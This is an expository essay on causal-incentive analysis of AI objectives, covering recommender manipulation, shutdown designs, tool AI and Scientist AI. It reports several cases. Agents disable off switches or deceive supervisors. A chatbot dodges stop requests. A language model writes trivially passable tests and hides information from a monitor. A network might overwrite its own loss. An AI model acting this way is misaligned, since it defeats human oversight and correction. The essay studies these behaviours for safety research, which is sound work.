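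Preferences drifted even under a completely random recommender, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. A path-specific objective removes the reward for changing opinions, but opinions can still change as a side effect. The design is safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. The paper compares such a variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but stays shut when someone fumbles with it. Stability is hard to prove, though one counterexample is enough to disprove it. Political beliefs might be stable because people already face influences from many directions, but not if the articles a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them.

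#### Estimating clicks that no user ever makes

No experiment can show a user political posts while leaving them in the mood that neutral posts would have produced. Researchers can sometimes estimate the average result for a single step by combining separate experiments, but this generally fails over several steps. The difficulty arises when an action affects a variable that influences the score through both a path the designers want to keep and one they want to cut.

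Suppose an app tries out new posts. Half of its users stay for the evening when shown the usual posts, and half stay when shown the new ones. Staying changes a user's opinions, and users click on an advertisement only if they stayed and their opinions changed. The designers are willing to reward posts for keeping people on the app but not for changing their opinions. They therefore need to know how many people would click if they stayed or left as they would with the new posts, but held the opinions they would have had with the usual posts.

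If the same people stay with either set of posts, the answer is half. If the new posts keep exactly the people who would have left with the usual ones, the answer is zero, because everyone who stays has unchanged opinions. No experiment can distinguish these two possibilities, because each person can be given only one set of posts on a given evening. An experiment can show that half of the users stay with each set, but not whether they are the same half.

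This is the *identification problem*. In a simulation, researchers can replay the same evening with different posts, but outside a simulation they need further assumptions about how the two cases are related. A wrong estimate of $Z$ gives the recommender a worse score to learn from, but it does not restore the control incentive as long as the estimate does not depend on the recommender's current action.

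In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to learn, from records of what users saw and chose, how preferences change. Their method assumes that researchers know how people choose between items given their preferences, though it still performed well in a test where this assumption was somewhat wrong. It also needs records from sufficiently varied recommenders. They approximated how preferences would change "naturally" by using a recommender that picks items at random.

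They trained one recommender only for long-term engagement. Another got equal credit for three things: actual engagement, the engagement its items would have had under users' initial preferences, and the engagement they would have had under the "natural" ones. These are the results for simulated users whose behaviour the researchers knew exactly:

| Measure | Engagement only | All three measures |
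|---|---|---|
| Actual engagement | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Under initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under "natural" preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The second recommender lost about 30% of its engagement but served users' original preferences far better. Training on the learned model of users instead of the users themselves gave a similar improvement. The objective still rewards actual engagement, which the recommender can raise by changing users' preferences, so the control incentive remains, although the two added terms can outweigh it. Carroll and colleagues warn that real users are more complicated than their simulated ones, and that the approach will penalise some harmless changes.

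### A shutdown instruction

An AI system should respond to an instruction to shut down, but it should have no reason to influence whether a person gives one. Since no variable can have both incentives with respect to a single decision, a model of shutdown needs two decisions. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the chain

$$\text{earlier behaviour}\to\text{instruction}\to\text{decision to obey}\to\text{shutdown}\to\text{human's utility}.$$

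The paper's example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window if the user does ask. In this model, shutdown also covers any other systems the AI has set up.

Carey and Everitt give three conditions under which a person can rely on the instruction. Let $H$ be the instruction, $\mathrm{pa}^H$ what the person has observed, $U$ the person's utility (not the system's score), and $U_{\text{off}}$ their utility if the system shuts down.

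- *Obedience*: the system always shuts down if told to, so $P(\text{off}\mid \mathrm{do}(H=\text{off}))=1$.
- *Vigilance*: the person gives the instruction whenever $\mathbb{E}[U\mid \mathrm{pa}^H]<\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}}\mid \mathrm{pa}^H]$.
- *Caution*: shutting the system down does no harm on average, so $\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}}]\ge 0$.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the system does not harm the person on average. Whenever shutting down would be better, a vigilant person tells the system to shut down, and an obedient system does. Otherwise, letting it continue is at least as good. The person therefore does at least as well as if the system had always shut down, and caution ensures that the value to them of always shutting down is at least zero. Without caution, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

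A system can have a response incentive and still do the opposite of what the person asks, so obedience is a much stronger requirement. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what they really want, and then disobeys. It shuts down in the right cases, but the user has no control over it. If the user came to care only about having their instructions followed, this chatbot would leave them worse off than if it had shut down.

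To remove the incentive to control the instruction, a designer can cut the path from the earlier behaviour to it. *Utility indifference*, the older method, gives the system a compensating reward for being shut down, so that it gains nothing by preventing or provoking the instruction. In effect, it chooses its earlier behaviour as though the instruction will never come. *Causal indifference* scores the system in two imagined cases, one with the instruction and one without:

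$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R^N\mid\mathrm{do}(H=\text{continue})]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[R^S\mid\mathrm{do}(H=\text{off})].$$

Here $R^N$ is the normal reward and $R^S$ is a penalty of $k$ for failing to shut down. Carey and Everitt classify this as a path-specific objective in which the instruction is the protected variable.

Suppose a chatbot earns 10 points per session and can spend 1 point on keeping its stop button working. Under utility indifference, it lets the button fail because it plans only for the case where no stop instruction arrives, and 10 is more than 9. Under causal indifference, maintaining the button earns 9 points if no instruction arrives and 0 if one does, while neglecting it earns 10 and $-k$. Any penalty $k$ above 1 therefore makes maintenance worthwhile, and the chatbot can still respond to a stop instruction.

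Now suppose the chatbot has a fault and could send a message that would lead the user to shut it down, but would lose 0.1 points by sending it. The message would affect only the instruction, which the calculation holds fixed in both cases, so the chatbot would gain nothing to offset the loss. Removing the control incentive therefore removes any reason to inform the user as well as the reason to mislead them. Carey and Everitt must assume that the system's behaviour leaves the user vigilant to prove that causal indifference is safe.

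In the philosopher Elliott Thornley's formulation, a system must neither prevent nor cause shutdown requests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing them, because a system whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down.

Carey and Everitt propose maximising the reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. This works whenever some policy meets all three conditions, but two of them refer to the person's true utility. A designer who knew that utility could maximise it directly and would have much less need for a shutdown instruction. The choice of reward does not offer a simpler solution. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of problems, no single reward can make an agent that maximises the discounted sum of that reward meet all five standard criteria for accepting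 correction.

A supervisor can also override a system's actions without giving it an instruction. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, asked which reinforcement learning methods (training by trial and reward) teach a system to avoid being overridden. Q-learning values each situation by the best action available there, even if the supervisor would prevent that action. Langlois and Everitt prove that, given enough experience of every action in every situation, Q-learning learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, so it has no incentive to escape the override. One version of a related method, Sarsa, uses the actions the supervisor allows, and it learns to avoid situations where overrides are likely. Evolution strategies, which search for whatever policy earns the most reward, can also learn to deceive the supervisor.

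In a grid world with an off switch, Q-learning left the switch alone, while this version of Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. In a second grid world, drinking whisky gave the agent a small reward but made many of its later moves random. Q-learning drank the whisky, because a method that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores other changes to its actions. The other two methods avoided it. To get the desired behaviour in both cases, designers must be able to choose which changes the algorithm treats as overrides and which as part of the world.

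### Tests on language models

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used a language model to test a related way of cutting paths. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action partly for what happens later, so the model can gain from an early action that makes later rewards easier to get. Their method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how the step turns out. Using the path test for control incentives, they prove that a model trained this way has no control incentive on later states or rewards at any step. It can still respond to its current state.

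In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, so it scored well on its own tests but badly on a separate set of good ones. In ten training runs with the new method, it earned less training reward but solved the problems better. In another experiment, ordinary training led the model to record an applicant's nationality in its notes on a loan application in a way that a monitor would not notice. The new method prevented this.

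The protection covers only plans that take several steps, so the model still has an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step, for example by flattering them. If the overseer's approval depends on actual outcomes, the original problem can return. Farquhar and colleagues also expect the method to miss good plans that the overseer cannot recognise, and they do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. Both language-model experiments had only two steps and used a model much weaker than those of late 2026.

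Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, adjust a language model's internal activity so that its answers respond to evidence but not to pressure from a confident user. This leaves open whether the model has a reason to influence the user. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites work from April 2026 in which Cullen and colleagues applied a shutdown design based on random choice to language models.

There appear to be no published large-model tests of counterfactual oracles, path-specific objectives that estimate a protected variable, or causal indifference. The company-profit oracle had a single layer of 128 artificial neurons, and the recommenders in the news simulation had 100 each.

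## Whether tracking the world makes an objective world-directed

Before the town published anything, the flood forecaster's forecast went into a drawer each evening, and a program compared it with the river the next day. The forecaster had to track storms to score well, but it could not affect the river. Four tests give conflicting answers about whether its objective was about the river, and there is a reasonable case for each test.

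The simplest test is to check what the score depends on. Nobody can calculate this score without checking the street. With the same gauge reading and forecast on two evenings, the forecaster may score 1 on one and 0 on the other, only because the river behaved differently. By definition, an output-directed objective concerns only what the system outputs for a given input, so this score seems not to be output-directed. The test also applies to the objective alone, regardless of what the system is connected to.

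But an optimal policy depends only on expected scores, and averaging removes the river from those:

| Gauge reading | Expected score for "flood" | Expected score for "no flood" |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| No storm | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A clerk who graded forecasts from this table, without looking outside, would rank all policies in the same order as the real score. The table only assigns grades to outputs given inputs, so the objective looks output-directed after all.

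Unfortunately, we can write such a table for any single decision. If the town publishes the forecasts and every warning causes a flood, the "flood" column rises to 1 in both rows and the other column stays the same. But the clerk needs different information to fill in the two tables. If the forecasts stay in the drawer, old records of the gauge and the river are enough, because the river does the same thing whichever forecast is in the drawer. Exactly one of the two forecasts will be right, so each row adds up to 1. If the forecasts are published, the rows add up to more than 1, and the clerk has to know what a warning does to the river.

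The content test does not capture this difference because the scoring formula is the same in both cases. It also classifies nearly every useful system as world-directed, with exceptions such as a program that prints primes.

### Influence, potential gains and adaptation

The control-incentive test does distinguish an unpublished forecast from one the town acts on. The only arrow out of the unpublished forecast leads to the score, so there is no control incentive on the flood, and by this test the objective is not world-directed. Once the town acts on the forecasts, there is also a path to the score through the flood, and the objective counts as world-directed. The argument for this test is that designers worry about whether the system can do better by changing the river.

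Yet the system may be harmless because its outputs go into a drawer, not because of its objective. Imagine a second system that scores 1 whenever the street stays dry, whatever it outputs, and whose outputs also go into a drawer. Nothing it does can affect its score, so it has no control incentive on the flood either, even though "keep the street dry" is clearly an objective about the world.

The value-of-control test works better for this system. With power over the river, the system's expected score would rise from 0.7 to 1. The forecaster's, as calculated earlier, would rise from 0.9 to 1. By this test, both objectives are about the river, provided the power exists. Everitt and colleagues consider value of control important for safety because it identifies what an agent would influence if it could, which matters if someone may later open the drawer.

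The size of the gain from controlling the river is a poor guide to whether the forecaster's objective is world-directed, though. With a perfect gauge, the forecaster would gain nothing from controlling the river, although it is still scored the same way. It would also gain nothing in the town where every warning causes a flood, because it already scores 1 there by warning every night. By this test, a forecaster that causes daily floods would not count as having a world-directed objective, while one whose forecasts nobody reads would.

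The forecaster and the dry-street system would also use power over the river differently. The dry-street system would gain only from keeping the street dry, while the forecaster would do equally well with a street that always flooded, provided it forecast floods. The *FAQ* on goal agnosticism relies on this distinction in its question about *unconditional* preferences over external world states. The dry-street system has such a preference, whereas the forecaster's preference is conditional on what it has forecast.

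A related argument, from an online debate about tools, is that a calculator can be described as a consistent agent that aims at correct answers, but it isn't useful to describe it as preferring some states of the outside world to others. On this view, tools are agents with oddly shaped, mostly conditional goals. The forecaster is a harder case because, unlike a calculator's, its correct answers depend on the weather. But as long as the forecasts stay in the drawer, its table of expected grades doesn't depend on its answers, just as a multiplication table doesn't depend on a calculator's. Publishing the forecasts ends that independence, and the forecaster can then have a reason to flood the street without any unconditional preference for floods. Another participant in the debate doubted that anyone yet understands the difference between tools and agents well enough to draw such lines, and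 compared it to the difference between living and non-living matter.

The fourth test is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues motivate it with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but only by accident, since it would be the same rock if the pipe were wider. They argue that only a system that would adapt can be systematically trying to influence something. For the forecaster, the test is whether its policy would change if its forecasts began to cause floods.

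A frozen policy would not change. Developers who tried out policies in the town would switch to always warning, but those who retrained the gauge-following policy on each year's records would keep that policy. The adaptation test can therefore detect a tendency to steer before the opportunity arises, but its result depends on the training method as well as the score. The analyst also needs some foresight, because in the formal version experimenters change how a variable depends on its existing inputs. The diagram must therefore already have an arrow from the forecast to the river, even if that arrow currently has no effect.

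The table compares the tests. The last column assumes that developers train by trying policies out.

| System | Score depends on the flood | Control incentive on the flood | Value of control of the flood | Policy adapts to its effect on the flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster with a drawer | yes | no | 0.1 | yes |
| Forecaster whose every warning causes a flood | yes | yes | 0 | yes |
| Dry-street system with a drawer | yes | no | 0.3 | yes |
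| Program that prints primes | no | no | 0 | no |

### A matching score and its two sides

Much of this disagreement comes from the scoring formula. The forecaster scores 1 if $D=Y$, a condition that is symmetric in $D$ and $Y$, so changing the forecast or changing the river would fix a mismatch equally well. The causal paths determine which of these the forecaster can do. It can change only the forecast when the forecast is put in a drawer, but it can change both in the town with the dam.

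Philosophers discuss a similar asymmetry between beliefs and desires under the name *direction of fit*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls the direction mind-to-world for beliefs and world-to-mind for desires. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys, and the two lists could be identical word for word. If the purchases differ from the man's list, he has made a mistake in shopping, but if they differ from the detective's record, the mistake is in the record.

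Suppose the detective's employer pays for agreement between the record and the basket. The detective could earn the money by slipping items into the basket. By Anscombe's standard this would be cheating, because the record is supposed to follow what the shopper buys, but the payment would be the same. A matching score works like the payment. A forecaster's designers intend the forecast to fit the world, but the formula gives the same score if the forecaster changes the world to fit the forecast.

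Anscombe's version is about where the mistake lies, while Michael Smith proposed in 1994 to distinguish beliefs from desires by how they behave. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not, while a desire for it tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about. The distinction applies loosely to forecasts. When the forecaster follows the gauge, its forecast changes with the reading, as a belief would. When it always warns in the town with the dam, the warning persists even if the gauge shows no storm, much as a desire would, and the street then floods to match. The same score rewards both policies, each in a different setting.

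Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, raise counterexamples to Smith's account. In one, Fred is sure that it won't rain, and he stays sure even after he sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain. His belief persists as only a desire should on Smith's account. A forecaster with a 60% gauge resembles Fred, since its best policy is to forecast "no flood" whatever the reading. That forecast persists, but it doesn't keep the street dry. To work like a desire, a forecast must also have a causal path to the river.

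Their other complaint is that Smith's account is circular. An experienced driver who sees an apparent puddle on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. A perception makes someone give up a conflicting belief only if they take the perception to be accurate, and that is already a belief. Causal diagrams avoid this circularity because they define an intervention on the gauge without mentioning beliefs, but they don't explain what a belief is, which was Smith's aim.

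Another of Sobel and Copp's examples resembles the forecaster. Sue supports the 49ers but stops whenever they start losing. One might reply that Sue really wants to support whichever team wins, which is a matching objective. She satisfies it by changing her allegiance because she can't change the results. If she could bribe a referee, she could also satisfy it by helping her team win.

Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement for Smith's account. Lloyd Humberstone's 1992 analysis used higher-order states, roughly a person's intentions about whether an attitude or the world should change when the two don't match. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that Humberstone's analysis has a problem similar to Smith's and defends a normative account instead. According to *A State of Besire* (2021), philosophers still disagree about how to understand direction of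 fit. A normative account explains what the forecaster's designers want it to do, while the dispositional account describes how it will behave.

Some representations are both descriptive and directive. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of a hen's food call, which tells the chicks that there is food and also brings them to it. She defines the two roles by function. A representation is *directive* if its function is to guide its users to make its content true. It is *descriptive* if its content has to be true for its users to succeed by relying on it. The hen's call has a different content in each role. Its descriptive content is "there is food here", and its directive content is "come here to eat".

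A published flood warning can work in the same way. It describes a coming flood and directs the operators to lower the reservoir, and if this prevents the flood, the description turns out false. Millikan thinks human intentions are probably also of this kind, though they are closer to the warning that causes a flood. An intention to go to Paris guides the traveller's actions and describes the future they plan around.

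However, Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that theories like Millikan's imply that every representation both describes and directs. If so, the pushmi-pullyu category could not distinguish the hen's call from a forecast left in a drawer. The causal test can still distinguish them, because only the call changes what anyone does.

A designer can also build the two directions into separate parts of a system. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) represents beliefs as probabilities over hidden states of the world, and desires as preferences over what the agent will observe. The agent acts to reduce the gap between the outcomes it predicts and those it prefers. A forecaster built from the first part alone would estimate the river's state without preferring any particular state. The matching score used to train it could still reward influencing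 the river, so training could undo the separation.

### Optimising in one direction

Demski's *Partial Agency* asks how it is possible to optimise a measure of accuracy by changing only the belief. One answer concerns which effects a training method counts. Take the earlier forecaster that states a probability $F$, where the actual probability of a flood is $P=\alpha F+(1-\alpha)\,0.3$. Its expected squared penalty changes with the forecast at the rate

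$$\frac{d}{dF}\,\mathbb{E}[(F-Y)^2]=\underbrace{2(F-P)}_{\text{moving the forecast}}+\underbrace{\alpha(1-2F)}_{\text{moving the river}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, an honest forecast of 30% makes the first term zero and the second 0.08. A learner that follows both terms lowers its forecast to the distorted 23%, while one that follows only the first stops at 30%. Demski reports that one colleague calls this pattern "stop-gradients", because the training signal passes through only one of the two channels of influence. Another calls it "myopia".

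The essay argues that supervised learning has this property by default. Suppose a neural network could give a slightly worse answer to one question in a way that makes a later question much easier. The loss on the first question weakens the parts of the network that produced the manipulative answer. The gain on the later question strengthens the parts that answered it well, whether or not they contributed to the manipulation. Demski compares parts that benefit from the manipulation without being weakened for it to parasites, which grow at the expense of the manipulative parts until the manipulation stops. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reward the manipulation because it tracks how an action helps later.

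Demski calls these ideas very rough intuitions and asks whether someone could formalise them. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues offer some support. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited their influence on later predictions, but adding selection among learners often changed that. Training in one direction therefore depends on the particular procedure, and a developer can lose it by changing something other than the score.

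Commenters on the essay pointed out that the argument also leaves out interference with the grading of the current answer, since it covers only the effect of one answer on later questions. Training could produce a network containing its own optimiser that aims to minimise the number stored in the memory location that holds the loss. Such a network would answer a very wide range of questions well. If it became capable enough, it might find a flaw in the software that processes its output and overwrite either that number or the correct answer its output is compared with.

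One reply was that this goal requires a complicated model of the computer, so training would find a simpler goal first. The counter-reply was that the simpler goals would score worse with enough varied data and computing power. Neither side had experimental results. The dispute is partly about an arrow missing from the diagram. The drawer forecaster has no path from its forecast to the recorded outcome, and for a capable system, leaving out that path assumes that the grading software is secure.

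### One program, two drawings

The control-incentive test has so far looked like the best way to identify steering, provided the arrows are right. A more serious objection is that, even if every arrow is right, the result depends on which part of the machine counts as the system. Carey credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with the example, which is the Q-learner from earlier that acts on its own estimates of reward. The Q-learner has a control incentive on the next state of its environment when all of it is drawn as one agent, but not when only the part that picks actions is.

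Suppose such a program makes the forecasts in the town where every warning causes a flood. After enough experience, its estimates match the town's table of expected grades, which lists 1 for a warning after either reading and 0.21 or 0.95 for "no flood". The part that picks the forecast looks up the larger number in each row. Its score is that number, and the lookup doesn't involve the river. So this part has no control incentive on the flood, although it warns every night and the street floods every night. Carey observes that the influence in the second drawing may still be finely tuned to the objective.

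This is damaging because any single decision has a table of expected scores, so an analyst could in the same way redraw a system that steers as one that only looks up scores in a table. A developer who wanted a favorable safety report could get one just by choosing the right boundary.

Under the calculator argument, whether a system counts as a tool already depends on where its boundary is drawn. The calculator alone is a tool, but a larger system that uses it to pursue some state of the world is not. This seems harmless because the goal is in the rest of the larger system, where an inspector could look for it. The Q-learner may have no separate part that contains the goal, since one part picks the action with the highest estimate and the other learns to make the estimates accurate.

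*Actor-critic* systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, make the division explicit. A *critic* gives a score to each available action, and an *actor* chooses an action on that advice. The action affects the state of the environment, which determines the reward. If $Q(A)$ is the critic's score for the chosen action and $R$ is the actual reward, then

$$U_{\text{actor}}=Q(A),\qquad U_{\text{critic}}=-(R-Q(A))^2.$$

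The critic's opinion determines the actor's score, so the state is not on the path from the actor's choices to that score. The critic's only objective is to match the reward. Kenton and colleagues describe an apparently reasonable diagram that treats the critic as the only agent. In it, neither the state nor the reward lies on a directed path from the critic's scores to its utility, so the analysis finds no control incentive on either. Christiano raised this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt the whole method. In any practical sense, the combined system tries to influence both the state and the reward, and Everitt and colleagues concede that the actor behaves as if it had a control incentive that it lacks by definition.

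### Adding the mechanisms to the diagram

Kenton and colleagues reply by adding a node to the diagram for each variable's *mechanism*, the rule or probabilities that determine the variable from its inputs. The mechanism of a decision is its policy. Arrows between mechanisms show which rules change when other rules change.

Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slides the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and give the mouse time to learn, it starts choosing left. The diagram therefore gets an arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to the mouse's policy. The policy also changes if the ice is made so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, so there is an arrow from the mechanism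 for the ice too.

Further experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from the means to it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that position was only a means to getting cheese. The analyst can therefore determine by experiment which nodes are decisions and which are utilities, rather than assuming it.

The experiments identify two agents in the actor-critic system, the actor and the critic. Changing how the state responds to actions leads to different critic scores after training. The actor's policy also changes, but only because the critic's scores did. The diagram with the critic as the only agent was therefore wrong, and the test for a control incentive, which covers only one agent, does not apply to the correct diagram. If the analyst leaves out the critic and keeps only the action, the state and the reward,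 the action adapts to the state, and the single-agent test finds control incentives on both the state and the reward.

From this, Kenton and colleagues derive the rule that an ordinary influence diagram should be trusted only if no mechanism other than a policy has an incoming arrow. The second drawing of the Q-learner breaks this rule. Its utility is an estimate that the program learned from experience, so the utility's mechanism changes whenever the environment does. In the town, the estimate for a warning on a night without a storm report rises from 0.05 to 1 once warnings cause floods. The table therefore tracks how the river responds to warnings, even though it seemed to remove the river from the picture.

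The rule also affects the proposal in *Agent Incentives* to reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the original user predicts. If engineers fit that model to past clicks, as is common, then a change in how posts influence users changes the predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the recommender could then influence users in a goal-directed way, although the original diagram shows no control incentive on users' opinions. They think *Agent Incentives* probably means a different procedure, but the diagram alone cannot distinguish the two.

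The finding that the forecaster with a drawer has no control incentive stands, because nothing about the weather, the gauge or the grading program adjusts to its policy. It could fail if the dam operators, without reading any forecasts, studied the forecaster's program and managed the reservoir to suit it. The policy would then have a path to the flood, even though no single forecast would. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar case with two agents, in which the first agent's decision has no path to its own score, but its decision rule can still influence that score by changing how the second agent behaves. They leave open which agents would learn to exploit this influence.

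They also acknowledge that the labels depend on which variables the analyst includes. If the true utility is missing from the diagram, the procedure labels the variables that feed into it as utilities instead. Someone who recorded the town's warnings and floods, but not the forecaster's score, would conclude that the forecaster was pursuing floods. Carey adds that the results also depend on which quantities the analyst treats as mechanisms and which as ordinary variables, and calls for more research on this. The reply therefore doesn't establish a single correct diagram, but it does answer the objection that a convenient boundary can hide steering, at least where someone can change the environment, let the system retrain and check whether it adapts.

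Not everyone agrees that training matters. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines agency by whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs in a decision problem with hidden information, regardless of how the machine came about. On this account, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting on the world, though such actions exist only in the interpretation. A forecaster whose forecasts nobody sees might then count as acting on the river, which makes the account a poor guide to what the forecaster can actually do.

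*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. It finds the most random policy for each attainable level of expected utility, then measures how well the best of these policies predicts what the system does. If the forecast goes into a drawer, only a forecaster that follows the gauge can score 0.9 for matching, so the matching score predicts its behaviour perfectly. Assuming that it aims for a dry street doesn't help predict its behaviour, because every policy leaves the street equally dry and the most random one is a coin toss.

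But in the town where every warning causes a flood, always warning is the best way both to match the river and to flood the street, so the policy fits both aims perfectly. Telling them apart would require retraining the system with its forecasts back in the drawer, unseen. A system rewarded for matching would then go back to using the gauge, while one rewarded for floods would have no incentive to do so.

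### A model that only predicts text

In the first stage of its training, a language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. The more probability it gave to the token that follows, the better it scores. The diagram resembles that of the forecaster with a drawer. Events and the habits of writers influence both the passage and the next token, and the only arrow from the prediction goes to the score.

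By the content test, this objective is about text and only indirectly about what the text describes. If the next token in the training data completes a false statement, the model gets full credit for predicting that token. The model still has an incentive to respond to whatever shaped the passage, because doing so helps it predict the rest.

The objective is not world-directed by the control-incentive test, since people wrote the text before the model made any prediction. Value of control gives the opposite answer, because the model would benefit from being able to replace its training data with a single word repeated forever, which it would soon predict perfectly.

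Whether the system adapts again depends on what counts as the system. A frozen model does not adapt to a change in its effects. Training on a fixed set of texts doesn't either, because it treats every token as given. If the model's writings later enter a successor's training data, they affect the successor's score, not the original model's. *Machine learning, functions and goals* reaches a compatible conclusion through philosophical argument. It argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents because they exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs, and that systems trained by supervised learning are not.

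When a language model writes, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next one. If developers scored it on how well it predicted its own continuations, it could do well by writing something monotonous, much as the flood forecaster could move to a river that rarely floods. Training on existing text never scores those continuations, but later training with rewards scores what the model writes, which creates a path from its early tokens to its score. Developers usually train chatbots with rewards too, so the conclusions here apply only to the first stage of training.

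People disagree about how much reassurance the objective provides even for that stage. The defender of the calculator argument thinks that most models trained only to predict varied text are close to pure tools, but accepts that a prompt can be enough to give one goals. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen reports once believing that language models by themselves are just simulators and that a little further training would probably leave them safe, but now considers this wrong. All four tests classify the training objective and its surroundings, and a model may learn to pursue something else. Demski likewise warns in *Partial Agency* that a selection process that is indifferent to some channel of influence can still produce agents that care about it.

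## What the distinction shows about tool AI

The case for tool AI can be stated as an argument about incentives:

1. To be useful, a tool must be informed about the world, so its output has to depend on the world.
2. Rewarding this dependence creates response incentives. A control incentive on something in the world arises only if the output can also affect the score through it.
3. An objective can therefore reward a system for being informed without giving it a reason to influence the world.

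The flood forecaster whose forecasts stay in a drawer shows that this is possible, because it has to follow the storm but gains nothing by changing the river. But a forecast is useful only if people act on it, and in the town with the dam, that was enough to give the forecaster a reason to steer. The argument therefore also requires that when people act on a tool's output, the results don't feed back into the score used to train it.

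### From Google Maps to Scientist AI

Karnofsky argued for tool AI in 2012 without using causal diagrams. Google Maps, he wrote, is not designed to maximise any single quantity, so nothing would lead it to trick its user into taking a particular route. He thought that nearly all software worked this way or could easily be made to. IBM's Watson, which answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy*, could instead display its leading candidate answers with a score for each. Programmers would only have to separate the calculation from the action and replace the action with a summary. Karnofsky expected advanced AI in this form to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, and thought it might even help people work out how to build safe agents.

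The summary can reintroduce an incentive to influence the reader. The online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?* considers an AI that is asked to cure a disease and writes a report telling the patient to expect a painful death. The patient's horrified reaction to the report causes that death, which eliminates the disease. One participant replies that this AI is still designed as an agent, and that a tool would tend to choose its answer and its presentation separately, so it would not select the wording to make the answer true. In a causal diagram, selecting the wording by its predicted effect adds a path from the wording through the reader to the score. Google Maps has no such path as long as its designers choose the display for clarity.

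Karnofsky was describing programs whose steps a programmer can see and rearrange. Scientist AI, which Bengio and others proposed in 2025, is meant to achieve the same separation in a system that learns. The version that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 has three stages.

The first stage rewrites the training data. A sentence from a newspaper becomes a record that a certain author made a certain claim on a certain date. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as facts. The newspaper's claim becomes a hypothesis whose probability the system has to estimate. Ordinary language models learn to continue text as its authors would, which may include imitating their goals. This system is instead supposed to explain why the authors wrote what they did.

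The second stage trains the *Predictor* to approximate the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from this fixed dataset. A companion model proposes statements that might help explain the answer to a question, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each.

The third stage is ordinary code, called the *scaffold*, that queries the Predictor and selects what to release. It includes a *guardrail* that withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than saying nothing, would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm too much.

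The central requirement is that training be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that no training signal may depend on what happens because people use the predictions. This rules out rewarding the Predictor for good outcomes or keeping whichever version proved most accurate after release. In the town with the dam, developers could no longer try out policies and keep the best, which is how they would discover that always warning scores highest. They could still add last year's floods to the data for a new training run, as records to be explained. But if the town had issued a warning every night, those records would not show what the river does without one.

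Accuracy alone would not stop a Predictor from steering the world, as Bengio and colleagues show with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The probability of a step up equals whatever probability the Predictor publishes, provided it is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so an accurate Predictor could still guide the number towards 10. The formal definition of consequence-invariance prevents this by requiring symmetry between futures that the past and the system's prior beliefs don't distinguish. Because 10 and −10 are mirror images, a symmetric Predictor cannot steer towards one rather than the other. It could still pull the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The requirement applies to the training process, since an imperfectly trained Predictor may break the symmetry by accident.

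The results so far are mathematical. The 2026 paper lists what the data-rewriting stage must achieve but does not give a complete algorithm for it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) describes plans to use Scientist AI as a guardrail on other companies' systems and as a research assistant that generates hypotheses. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, is also working on versions that can act. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

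### A forecaster joined to a chooser

A tool can become part of a system that steers. Suppose the town's dam has gates, and the forecaster estimates the chance of a flood for each gate position, shut and open. With the gates shut, the street floods exactly when there is a storm, as before. With the gates open, it floods on 10% of nights whatever the weather.

| Gauge reading | Flood risk, gates shut | Flood risk, gates open |
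|---|---|---|
| Storm | 79% | 10% |
| No storm | 5% | 10% |

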